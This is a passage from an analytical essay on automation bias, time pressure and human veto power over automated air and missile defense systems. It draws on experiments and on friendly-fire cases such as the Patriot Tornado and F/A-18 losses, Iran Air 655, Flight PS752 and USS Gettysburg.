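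In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, participants had a rifle-mounted device that lit up when they aimed at a friend in some rounds, and a handheld map of friendly positions in others. With either aid, they shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did unaided. Bryant and Smith also describe a military system for vehicles that completes a transponder query in less than a second. When decisive evidence is available that quickly, even a short window can be enough. But a missing reply could mean that the target is an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

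In the second experiment, the map showed where friendly soldiers had been 10 seconds earlier. Participants shot at far more friendly soldiers, while their rate of shooting enemies hardly changed. Telling them about the delay made no difference, but they had all already done a round with it, which may have set their habits. The same lag matters more in the air, where an airliner flying at 250 m/s covers 2.5 km in 10 seconds. A crew that uses its few seconds to check an old picture can therefore become more confident and still be wrong.

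Bryant and Smith's instructions stressed the urgency of stopping every enemy, because participants in earlier trials had been so worried about shooting friends that they held back too often. The number of friends shot partly reflects that instruction, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real soldiers would make the same mistake.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) used a task closer to air defense. Participants classified moving objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile, under a time limit. Because they had a rule to follow, they didn't need to look for outside evidence, but they still made errors under time pressure.

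Kaza and colleagues studied which tracks a computer should pass to a person whose accuracy falls as the number of tracks rises. In one of their examples, the penalty is 8 points for wrongly calling a track hostile, 12 for missing a hostile track, and 0.5 for each referral to a person. If the computer puts the chance that a track is hostile at 40%, its expected penalty is 4.8 points whether it calls the track hostile or not. Referring the track to an operator who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the expected penalty to about 1.5, including the referral. Referring it to an overloaded operator who is only guessing raises the penalty to 5.3, so the computer should classify the track itself.

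If the computer assigns a 95% probability that the track is hostile, its expected penalty is 0.4 points, and referring the track to the good operator would raise that to about 1.7. In the experiment, choosing the most useful tracks to refer produced significantly better results than a policy that ignored what the computer had observed about each track. This is a sensible way to use a person's limited time, but it depends on the computer's confidence estimates being accurate, because the operator would never see a track that the computer had mislabeled with high confidence.

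### What a deadline does to checking

Research on time pressure suggests that a deadline changes which checks people make, as well as how many they finish. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues summarize the usual responses in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. People work faster, concentrate on the information they consider most important, and skip some information entirely. They may also stick to one way of solving the problem even when a better one exists. A missile crew can see the computer's label on the screen, but getting a flight plan or another unit's radar picture takes effort, so a hurried operator is likely to drop that outside evidence first.

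That makes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice more than its accuracy justifies, more likely. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automation, discussed the problem in a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision aids. ARI quotes her conclusion that high levels of automation are "not advisable" in military command and control, because the systems are complex and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. ARI also cites her paper for the claim that automation bias gets worse as engagement times shrink.

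An experiment by Boussemart, Cummings and others tested part of that claim. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions, either by hand or with an automated planner. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. Under this pressure, the odds of participants using the planner roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4 times).

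The quality of their plans did not fall significantly, so relying on the computer may have been sensible. The best performer in the hurried version accepted the automated plan and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Others said afterward that they should have used the planner but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The experiment shows that people turn to automation when rushed, but not whether they miss its mistakes, because the planner's solutions always met the basic requirements.

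Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did test people with faulty advice. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

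where I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the expert's final one. An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI suggest 60% and settles on 50% has a reliance of 0.5. A score of 0 means ignoring the AI, and a score of 1 means adopting its answer.

Experts relied on the AI significantly more with a time limit than without one. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7%. The deadline did not make this more frequent, but it made their errors larger. Overall, the AI improved accuracy and offset some of the harm from time pressure. This supports a modest version of Cummings's concern, since the deadline made experts rely on the AI somewhat more but they did not simply defer to it. Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting earlier experiments, one in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less.

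Extra time makes a more careful check possible but does not guarantee one, since the operator still needs a reason to make it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 American adults made judgments about images, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answers, with 60 seconds for each round. The median first answer came after 4 seconds and the median revised answer after 7, and participants ran out of time in only 68 of more than 60,000 rounds. They ended most rounds with over 50 seconds unused, though they had much less at stake than a missile crew.

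Differences in what participants have at stake may explain part of the evidence for automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The other four all used experts doing work that resembled their jobs. Experiments with students or online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily a professional crew would accept a bad recommendation.

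Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, provide some military evidence for this. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify targets in a hypothetical military scenario. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey for a little course credit, and they had not spent months watching a system that is nearly always right.

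That experience could make a crew worse at checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The crew of a reliable missile-defense system gets little practice at disagreeing with it. Professional training does not remove the problem. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among pilots.

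### The time needed and the time available

None of these experiments tested a trained air defense crew on a mislabeled track with varying deadlines, so any comparison with real engagement windows is rough. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator takes 3 seconds to find the track and read its data, 7 to compare it with the traffic around it, 10 to ask another unit about it and hear the answer, and 2 to stop the shot. The total is 22 seconds, between the APL figure and Foster's.

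*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 hospital clinicians under a time limit meant to imitate the urgency of an emergency room. After hearing a recorded description of each patient, they had 30 seconds to finish choosing treatments. In a pilot test, that was long enough to answer most of the questions but short enough to force some decisions. Many missile crews would have less than 30 seconds to check a target.

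The table below treats a check for misclassification as possible if the operator has more than 30 seconds, marginal between 10 and 30, and impossible below 10. These thresholds are for an operator who is already watching a single track and needs nobody's permission. The time windows are the ones calculated or reported in the previous section.

| Threat | Decision window | Check for misclassification |
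|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at high altitude | Usually minutes | Possible |
| ICBM in midcourse | Minutes | Possible |
| Sea-skimmer at 300 m/s, semi-automatic mode | About 77 s | Possible |
| Hypersonic glider at 1,500 m/s, tracked at 150 km | About 60 s | Possible |
| Attack drone at 50 m/s, detected at 5 km | About 52 s | Possible |
| Sea-skimmer at 900 m/s, 27.6 km horizon | About 20 s | Marginal |
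| Mortar shell from 4 km | About 12 s | Marginal, but rarely needed |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile, USS Mason | 9–15 s | Marginal at best |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer, 18.5 km horizon | Just under 10 s | Ruled out |
| Sea-skimmer at 300 m/s, automatic mode | Less than 6 s before launch | Ruled out |
| ICBM in boost phase | Zero | Ruled out |

A window that is too short for this check may still leave time for a simpler one. With 9 to 15 seconds, a destroyer captain can apply a rule he already knows, such as firing at any ballistic missile heading for his ship. He can also stop the shot if someone calls out that the track is friendly, but he is unlikely to find that out himself.

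A crew that has time to check one target may barely have time when several appear at once. If four subsonic missiles appear together, the crew has about 19 of the 77 seconds for each. A crew that wants time for a second shot at the 900 m/s missile has only about 10 seconds to decide, which is barely enough for a check.

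## What happens when the system fires unless someone stops it?

A crew with only ten seconds for each missile cannot check every one properly, so commanders may let the system fire by default. The crew then makes its main decision before any threat appears, when officers enter and activate an engagement doctrine, a set of criteria such as speed, heading and distance. The computer compares each track with the doctrine and fires at those that match. The crew can see the tracks, the weapons and the doctrine in force, but the system can launch without a response from anyone.

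Depending on the system, the crew can stop a shot by blocking fire at one track, leaving automatic mode, disabling the launchers or aborting an interceptor in flight. Leaving automatic mode or disabling the launchers also interrupts the defense against every other target, so during a raid, an operator who doubts one track has good reason to hesitate before doing either.

### Automatic fire on warships

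In the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, officers enter both semi-automatic and automatic doctrine, then monitor its status while the computer works out the engagements, according to Whitely. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001) write in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* that the version for aircraft carriers fires automatically only if the track meets the self-defense criteria and the computer is confident enough that the track is real.

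The second condition rests on the score that the system gives each track to rule out clutter, such as echoes from waves or land. The Navy requires the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years". Thomas and colleagues give the formula for a new track's score:

score = log₁₀(1/E)

where E is the number of such tracks per hour that random echoes would be expected to produce. One false track per 1,000 hours gives a score of 3. If that is too low for automatic fire, the system waits for the next detection and calculates the chance that a random echo would have appeared where the computer expected the object to be:

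Pfa = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

Here A is the size of the window in which the computer expects the next echo, G is the size of the self-defense region around the ship, and N is the number of echoes in that region during one sweep of the radar. With 50 echoes and a window covering one ten-thousandth of the region, the chance of an echo falling in the window is about 0.5%. If a track also requires an echo in the window, and the two probabilities simply multiply, the expected rate of false tracks falls by a factor of 200. A rate of one per 1,000 hours becomes one per 200,000 hours, or about one every 23 years.

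Many surveillance radars need four detections in seven sweeps before they report a track. The ship's system can report a track after a single detection if the radar measures a high closing speed and the object would soon reach the ship. This gives the crew more time, but the computer may also have a track ready for automatic fire very soon after anyone could have seen the object.

The score has two weaknesses as a safeguard. It measures whether an object exists, not whose it is, so a friendly jet flying toward the ship could get an excellent score. Only the doctrine's criteria, or a person, would protect that jet. The calculation also assumes that false echoes are random, so interference that repeatedly produces echoes in a consistent pattern could pass the test.

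How long the veto lasts depends on the weapon. The Rolling Airframe Missile, one of the system's main interceptors, guides itself once fired, so the veto ends at launch. Another interceptor, the Seasparrow, homes in on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target, so in principle a crew could still spoil the shot after launch by turning the radar beam away.

Whitely includes a fictional battle, adapted from a Navy planning document, that shows how the designers expected crews to use the system. Three amphibious ships are sailing off a hostile coast under very restrictive rules of engagement. Their tactical action officers have already entered a self-defense doctrine. When an aircraft leaves a crowded commercial air route, its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile", and when it releases missiles, to "positive hostile". The system alerts the officers,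 who first engage in semi-automatic mode, then switch to automatic for the last missiles. One ship is cut off from the shared radar picture but survives because its system automatically launches at a missile the others missed.

The people who built automatic mode wrote this story to argue for it, and the plot helps their case because the aircraft shows it is hostile by firing. Still, the order of use is sensible. The officers keep the power to approve engagements while the aircraft's identity is in doubt and give it up once the targets are missiles in flight.

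On cruisers and destroyers with the Aegis combat system, the setting closest to Patriot's automatic mode is Auto Special. Once the crew activates a doctrine in this setting, Aegis fires at any track that matches it unless someone intervenes. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes the Navy's ordinary sequence, in which operators choose the weapon and the computer calculates the timing and the intercept point. It reports that the whole process takes seconds from detection to engagement. Auto Special removes the operator's approval from that sequence, and the crew may have only seconds to veto an engagement.

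Phalanx, the Navy's short-range gun, leaves hardly any time for a veto. Its radar tracks both the target and the gun's rounds, so the computer can correct the aim during firing. If it opens fire when a missile is 1.5 km away, the missile would reach the ship in 5 seconds at 300 m/s and in less than 2 seconds at 900 m/s. An operator can stop the gun mid-burst but cannot recall rounds already fired. The more useful human decisions are whether to put Phalanx in automatic mode and when to take it out, for example because a helicopter is about to land.

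### Patriot's automatic mode

Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none". It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence how the computer conducts an engagement. An operator can put an "engage hold" on a particular track or stop the process altogether, but has little opportunity to adjust the computer's reasoning while leaving the rest of the defense running.

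Hawley calls Patriot's rules brittle because they work on clear cases and fail on unusual or ambiguous ones. Operators have to resolve the ambiguous cases, which they can do only if they have enough time and skill. Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system built for nuclear war, and early studies by Hawley and his colleagues suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

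Crews departed from the guidance during the 1991 Gulf War, when they turned on automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, which he attributes to errors in classification and identification. But no one shot down a friendly aircraft, and the Army left the war with great confidence in Patriot. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training did not cover this.

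Crews can use automatic mode for ballistic missiles while still requiring operator approval to fire on aircraft. This is a reasonable division because ballistic missiles leave less time and are rarely friendly. However, the effect of an operator's silence then depends on how the computer classifies the target. If it labels a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, the system will fire on the aircraft unless an operator stops it.

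### The loss of the F/A-18

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then wanted a second look at each target before the system could fire, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers put on standby. The computers could still select targets, but nothing would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

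In April, a Patriot radar had electromagnetic interference, and the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The false track already met the criteria, so the first available launcher fired.

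The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its seeker as it gets close. While searching for a ballistic missile, the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 in the area. The collision destroyed the jet and killed its pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Hawley's accounts differ on what Patriot mistook for a ballistic missile. His 2007 report states briefly that it was the F/A-18. His more detailed 2017 account describes a false track with no object behind it, and says the interceptor switched from that track to a real aircraft near the end of its flight. If the later account is right, checking the identity of nearby aircraft might not have revealed the mistake, and someone would have had to doubt that the ballistic missile existed.

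Putting the launchers on standby restored a form of approval, since no missile could leave until a person acted. But the same order both prepared the launchers and released the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the crews could have readied their launchers and would still have had to approve the engagement. This would have slowed their response to a real ballistic missile, but it would have made the second look a separate step.

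The crew could still have aborted the interceptor after launch. An Army board decided that there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considered this unwarranted hindsight. The director probably had little time. If the interceptor flew 15 km at an average of 1,000 m/s, he had 15 seconds to notice a launch he had not intended, realize that the track was false and get an abort order to the battery. Checking a target in that time is marginal at best, even for an operator already watching the right track.

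US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that phase of the war. Nine succeeded against ballistic missiles, and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but the two losses changed how the Army thought about the system. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training its crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

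### Experiments on consent and exception

Psychologists call a design that requires approval management by consent, and one that leaves the operator only a veto management by exception.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well people use the power to approve an automated system's actions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction included conflicting goals or the aircraft's computers carried it out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice, especially under time pressure, and let the automation continue. They were worst at catching the computers' errors, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

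On some aircraft, for example, entering a new runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots often do not check for the deletion because they do not expect it. In a simulator study he cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

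In the F/A-18 engagement, the director also gave an order and the system did more than he expected. This suggests that a display should show what an action will cause as well as what the machine is doing now. A warning that readying a launcher would fire it at once might have helped the director more than a few extra seconds would have.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. Telling operators to distrust the machine may therefore not make them better at catching its mistakes. They also need to know what it is likely to do next.

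The pilot experiment shows that management by consent can fail, but it did not test whether management by exception fails more often. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two in 2002 in a task where one person supervised several simulated remotely operated vehicles searching for targets. They varied the level of automation and the reliability of the computer's advice. Management by consent performed better than both manual control and management by exception.

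Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found more mixed results. In their simulation, each operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. They compared four levels of automated help, with either infrequent or frequent changes to the plan. Management by exception, the highest level, scored best on several measures of performance, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake.

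The level that did worst in this experiment gave operators predictions of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. Operators tried to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once and became overwhelmed. The poor result for this more collaborative design came partly from a distracting display, so it is weak evidence against asking for approval in general.

These studies don't settle which design is better for missile defense, because their participants were managing schedules and vehicles over minutes. But the drone experiment shows why a single performance score can mislead: automatic action may complete more of the mission while causing more of the most serious mistakes. A missile-defense test that counted only intercepted missiles would also leave out such mistakes.

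Management by exception also makes it hard to decide when to intervene. In an experiment on a proposed air traffic control system, working controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. An air defense operator may similarly have too little evidence to override the computer early on, and by the time he has enough, the missile may have left the launcher.

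Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend management by consent because it keeps the operator involved, except when there is almost no time available. Their essay offers no new experiment, but the exception is sensible because asking for approval cannot keep an operator engaged in a decision he has no time to make. For slower threats, they want the display to show the steps behind the computer's recommendation and make the operator engage with them, for instance by criticizing the plan or asking what would happen if an assumption were wrong.

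### Does approval turn into a veto?

Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, approval becomes a time-limited veto. How far they are right depends on what the operator does in the seconds available.

| Operator's behavior | Approval required | Veto only |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along with every recommendation | Fires at threats and friendly aircraft | Fires at threats and friendly aircraft |
| Judges every track correctly in time | Fires only at threats | Fires only at threats |
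| Freezes or runs out of time | Fires at nothing | Fires at threats and friendly aircraft |

Bode and Watts are right that requiring approval from an operator who accepts everything adds a button press but no protection. Patriot crews before 2003 may have accepted nearly everything. An Army board criticized their training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment, and Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Such a crew might well have approved a false track in semi-automatic mode too.

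The two designs differ most when the operator does not respond, which becomes more likely as the window gets shorter. Suppose that during a heavy raid a system recommends attacking 100 tracks, of which 95 are missiles and 5 are friendly aircraft. The operator fails to respond to one in five of each and judges the rest correctly. If the system needs approval to fire, it does not fire at 19 of the missiles or at any friendly aircraft. If it fires unless the operator vetoes, it fires at all 95 missiles and one friendly aircraft.

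Now suppose there is little enemy activity and most apparent attacks are errors, so that of the 100 tracks, 5 are missiles and 95 are friendly aircraft. If the operator is as slow as before, requiring approval leaves one missile unopposed, while giving the operator only a veto leads the system to fire at 19 friendly aircraft.

The better default for an unanswered track depends on how likely it is to be a threat and how bad each mistake would be. If p is the probability that the track is a real threat, L the harm from failing to shoot at a threat, and F the harm from shooting at a friendly aircraft, firing by default does less expected harm when

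p > F/(F + L)

If shooting at a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as leaving a missile unopposed, p must be above 80%. A ballistic missile track may easily pass that threshold during an expected raid, but the same track may not on a quiet day, because false alarms make up a larger share of tracks when real attacks are rare.

The default also matters when permission has to come from far away. After the F/A-18 loss, Patriot units needed the Air Force's permission to fire, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, and Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the units never faced the consequences of a late answer.

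### The case for firing by default

The case for automatic mode is strongest in a saturation attack, in which the enemy sends more missiles than a crew can handle one by one. Hawley is one of the mode's sharpest critics, but he accepts that large ballistic missile raids require a high level of automation. He warns that operators can trust the system too much, but also that supervising it too closely can prevent it from responding in time.

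Suppose 20 missiles arrive together and the crew has 60 seconds to approve shots. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the crew can approve 6, leaving 14 missiles unopposed. If each engagement succeeds 80% of the time, about one of the 6 also gets through, for a total of about 15. In automatic mode, with enough interceptors for all 20, about 4 get through. Holding fire is a safe default when the system is wrong about the target, but in a real attack each missed approval can mean a warhead landing on an air base or a town.

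A crew could avoid the backlog by approving all 20 missiles as a group, which would bring the expected number of hits back down to about 4. Group approval would not add any scrutiny of individual tracks, but it would give the crew one chance to notice if the whole alarm was false.

Automatic mode helps less when the attack is smaller. Against 6 missiles, the same crew could approve every shot within its 60 seconds, and automatic mode would save no additional lives unless the crew froze or needed time for second shots. The F/A-18 engagement began with a single reported missile, so the number of targets did not justify firing without approval. However, even one ballistic missile can arrive too quickly for a crew to approve the shot.

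## Have operators stopped mistaken engagements when time was short?

Public records contain very few cases in which an operator stopped a mistaken engagement within seconds. In more cases nobody stopped the engagement, and in most of those the crew had a minute or more. Often someone on the same side had evidence that the target was friendly or civilian, but it did not reach or did not persuade the person who could stop the shot.

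### Tornado ZG710

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF board of inquiry's findings. The jet was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, got no reply and launched.

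In the board's account of this loss, the crew launched the missile themselves. Sharkey treats it as the failure of a fast veto, but the crew mistakenly approved a shot when doing nothing would have been safer.

The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, repeats the one-minute figure but also says, without giving a source, that three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft. That interval includes a repeated query and the interceptor's flight as well as the decision. If the three-minute figure is right, the track's slow progress was a clue that it was not a missile, since a missile at 700 m/s would cover 126 km in that time and a jet at 230 m/s only about 41 km.

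In some retellings, the crew had less than ten seconds. If this means the time they had to decide, it contradicts the board. The figure is closer to the interceptor's flight time, which would be 10 seconds over 10 km at 1,000 m/s.

The crew had little to check the computer's label against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them that the track was one of a pair and that the other jet's transponder was working. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query aircraft using an encrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted system that coalition aircraft also used. The board counted this as a contributory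 factor, although the codes might not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The board also criticized the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced against generic threats but had not practiced recognizing false alarms. The computer's criteria were also broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have.

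Broad classification criteria make an alarm less believable. Suppose that in one week 2,000 coalition aircraft descend near a battery, the computer mislabels one in 1,000 of them as an anti-radiation missile, and there is a one-in-five chance that Iraq fires a real one at the battery. The crew should expect an average of 2 false alarms and 0.2 real missiles that week, so an alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If shooting at a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as leaving a missile unopposed, as in the earlier example, firing makes sense only when that chance is above 80%. The real numbers are not public, but narrower criteria would have made the alarm more trustworthy even if the crew had no extra time.

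### Iran Air 655 and USS Sides

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had more time and much better equipment when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. About four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain, Will Rogers, announced that he would fire if it kept coming, and he fired three minutes later. The Pentagon's inquiry found that Rogers decided to engage about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

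Aegis fired on Rogers's authorization, not by default, and a higher commander had agreed to his plan by radio. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending and sending a military code associated with Iran's F-14s. An operator had kept his query aimed at the airport the airliner had just left, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. One officer called out that the track might be a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged him, but the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and nobody pursued the suggestion.

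The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship because its course would not bring it close, it was not using a fighter's radar, and F-14s had little known ability to attack ships. He also knew that Iranian aircraft had flown similar routes before without attacking. These reasons would have justified holding fire even against a real F-14, so he did not need to recognize the aircraft as an airliner.

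However, Carlson did not challenge the cruiser's decision. He later said he had assumed the more advanced ship had information he did not. The comparison between the two captains is also imperfect because Carlson was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading toward him. Still, a few minutes were enough for his crew to reach the right judgment with less capable equipment.

### Ukraine International Flight 752

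On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, an air defense unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The unit was using a Tor, a Russian short-range system that carries its radar, crew and missiles on one vehicle.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile when it was 19 km away. He said the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. A cruise missile at 300 m/s would take 63 seconds to fly 19 km. With the minimum range, interceptor speed and machine time from the sea-skimmer example, the operator would have had about 48 seconds to decide. The window could have been shorter if he was defending something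 other than his own position, but the distance alone does not explain a ten-second limit. The airliner had just taken off and was flying at roughly half the speed of such a missile.

Iran's accident investigators found in their 2021 final report that the crew had moved the vehicle without realigning its radar, which put its bearings off by about 105 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the coordination center. The unit's procedures did not allow an operator to launch if he could not reach the center and had no order to fire. He launched anyway, and fired a second missile about half a minute later.

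The rules therefore required the operator to hold fire unless the center approved a launch. But the vehicle could launch without that approval, so the rule depended on one person's obedience. A Canadian government forensic team, also reporting in 2021, found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. It blamed reckless and incompetent decisions at higher levels as well as the operator, and said that Iran had not properly explained the mistake. Iran had also left its airspace open during the alert, and several airliners had taken off safely that morning. A list of those departures would have given the operator a strong reason to doubt what his screen showed.

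### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces had been attacking with drones and cruise missiles, and the carrier's jets were returning from strikes on Yemen. According to Air Force Times (2025), reporting on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired one interceptor at each between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the interceptor hit it. The other interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

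Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that sailors across the carrier group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This finding applies to the whole group, so it does not establish that the cruiser's captain had long to decide. Early coverage had suggested that the crew might have been rushed, and Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had given sailors only seconds to decide in the past.

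The captain had poor information about the aircraft around the ship. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures in the ship's transponder-query equipment and in Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on duty did not know that the query equipment was faulty, which The Washington Times (2025) attributes to a shift change. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. By then, the crew believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier.

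Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. One operator had received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the jet reappeared, the crew labeled it a hostile missile. Another operator recognized it from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the message got stuck in the computer. Aegis is also supposed to send a query automatically before each launch and block the shot if it gets a friendly reply. Eyer writes that a software fault could delay those replies too, which would have disabled the automatic veto. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its report, but the report confirms the general pattern of equipment faults and people failing to speak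 up.

People outside the ship could also have intervened. Navy carrier groups use "command by negation," a form of consent by default in which subordinate commanders act on their own authority unless the admiral or his battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight for him, overrules them. Eyer reports that someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. At 11:25 the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had labeled a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

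The investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the second shot. That would have been hard, because only about a minute separated the two launches. In that time, he or his staff would have had to understand the first mistake, recognize that another jet was in danger and get an order to the cruiser. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for the minutes that followed. More friendly aircraft could have been at risk, and a temporary order to hold fire would not have required anyone to work out exactly what had gone wrong.

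The investigators mostly blamed the cruiser's captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Breaking Defense (2025), they also criticized over-reliance on information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people who saw a problem did not press their objections. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

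### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf war

The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 has added confirmed cases of friendly fire, but so far they provide little evidence about how missile-defense crews use a veto. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 1 March, and US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had shot them down by mistake. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. A second official said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment during the investigation.

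Who fired remains in dispute. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that Iranian pilots claim their raid confused a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. In December, Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. If a fighter pilot fired, the case involves a pilot choosing a target from the air, not a crew supervising an automated battery.

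A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. According to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), Central Command preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 after a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected and survived.

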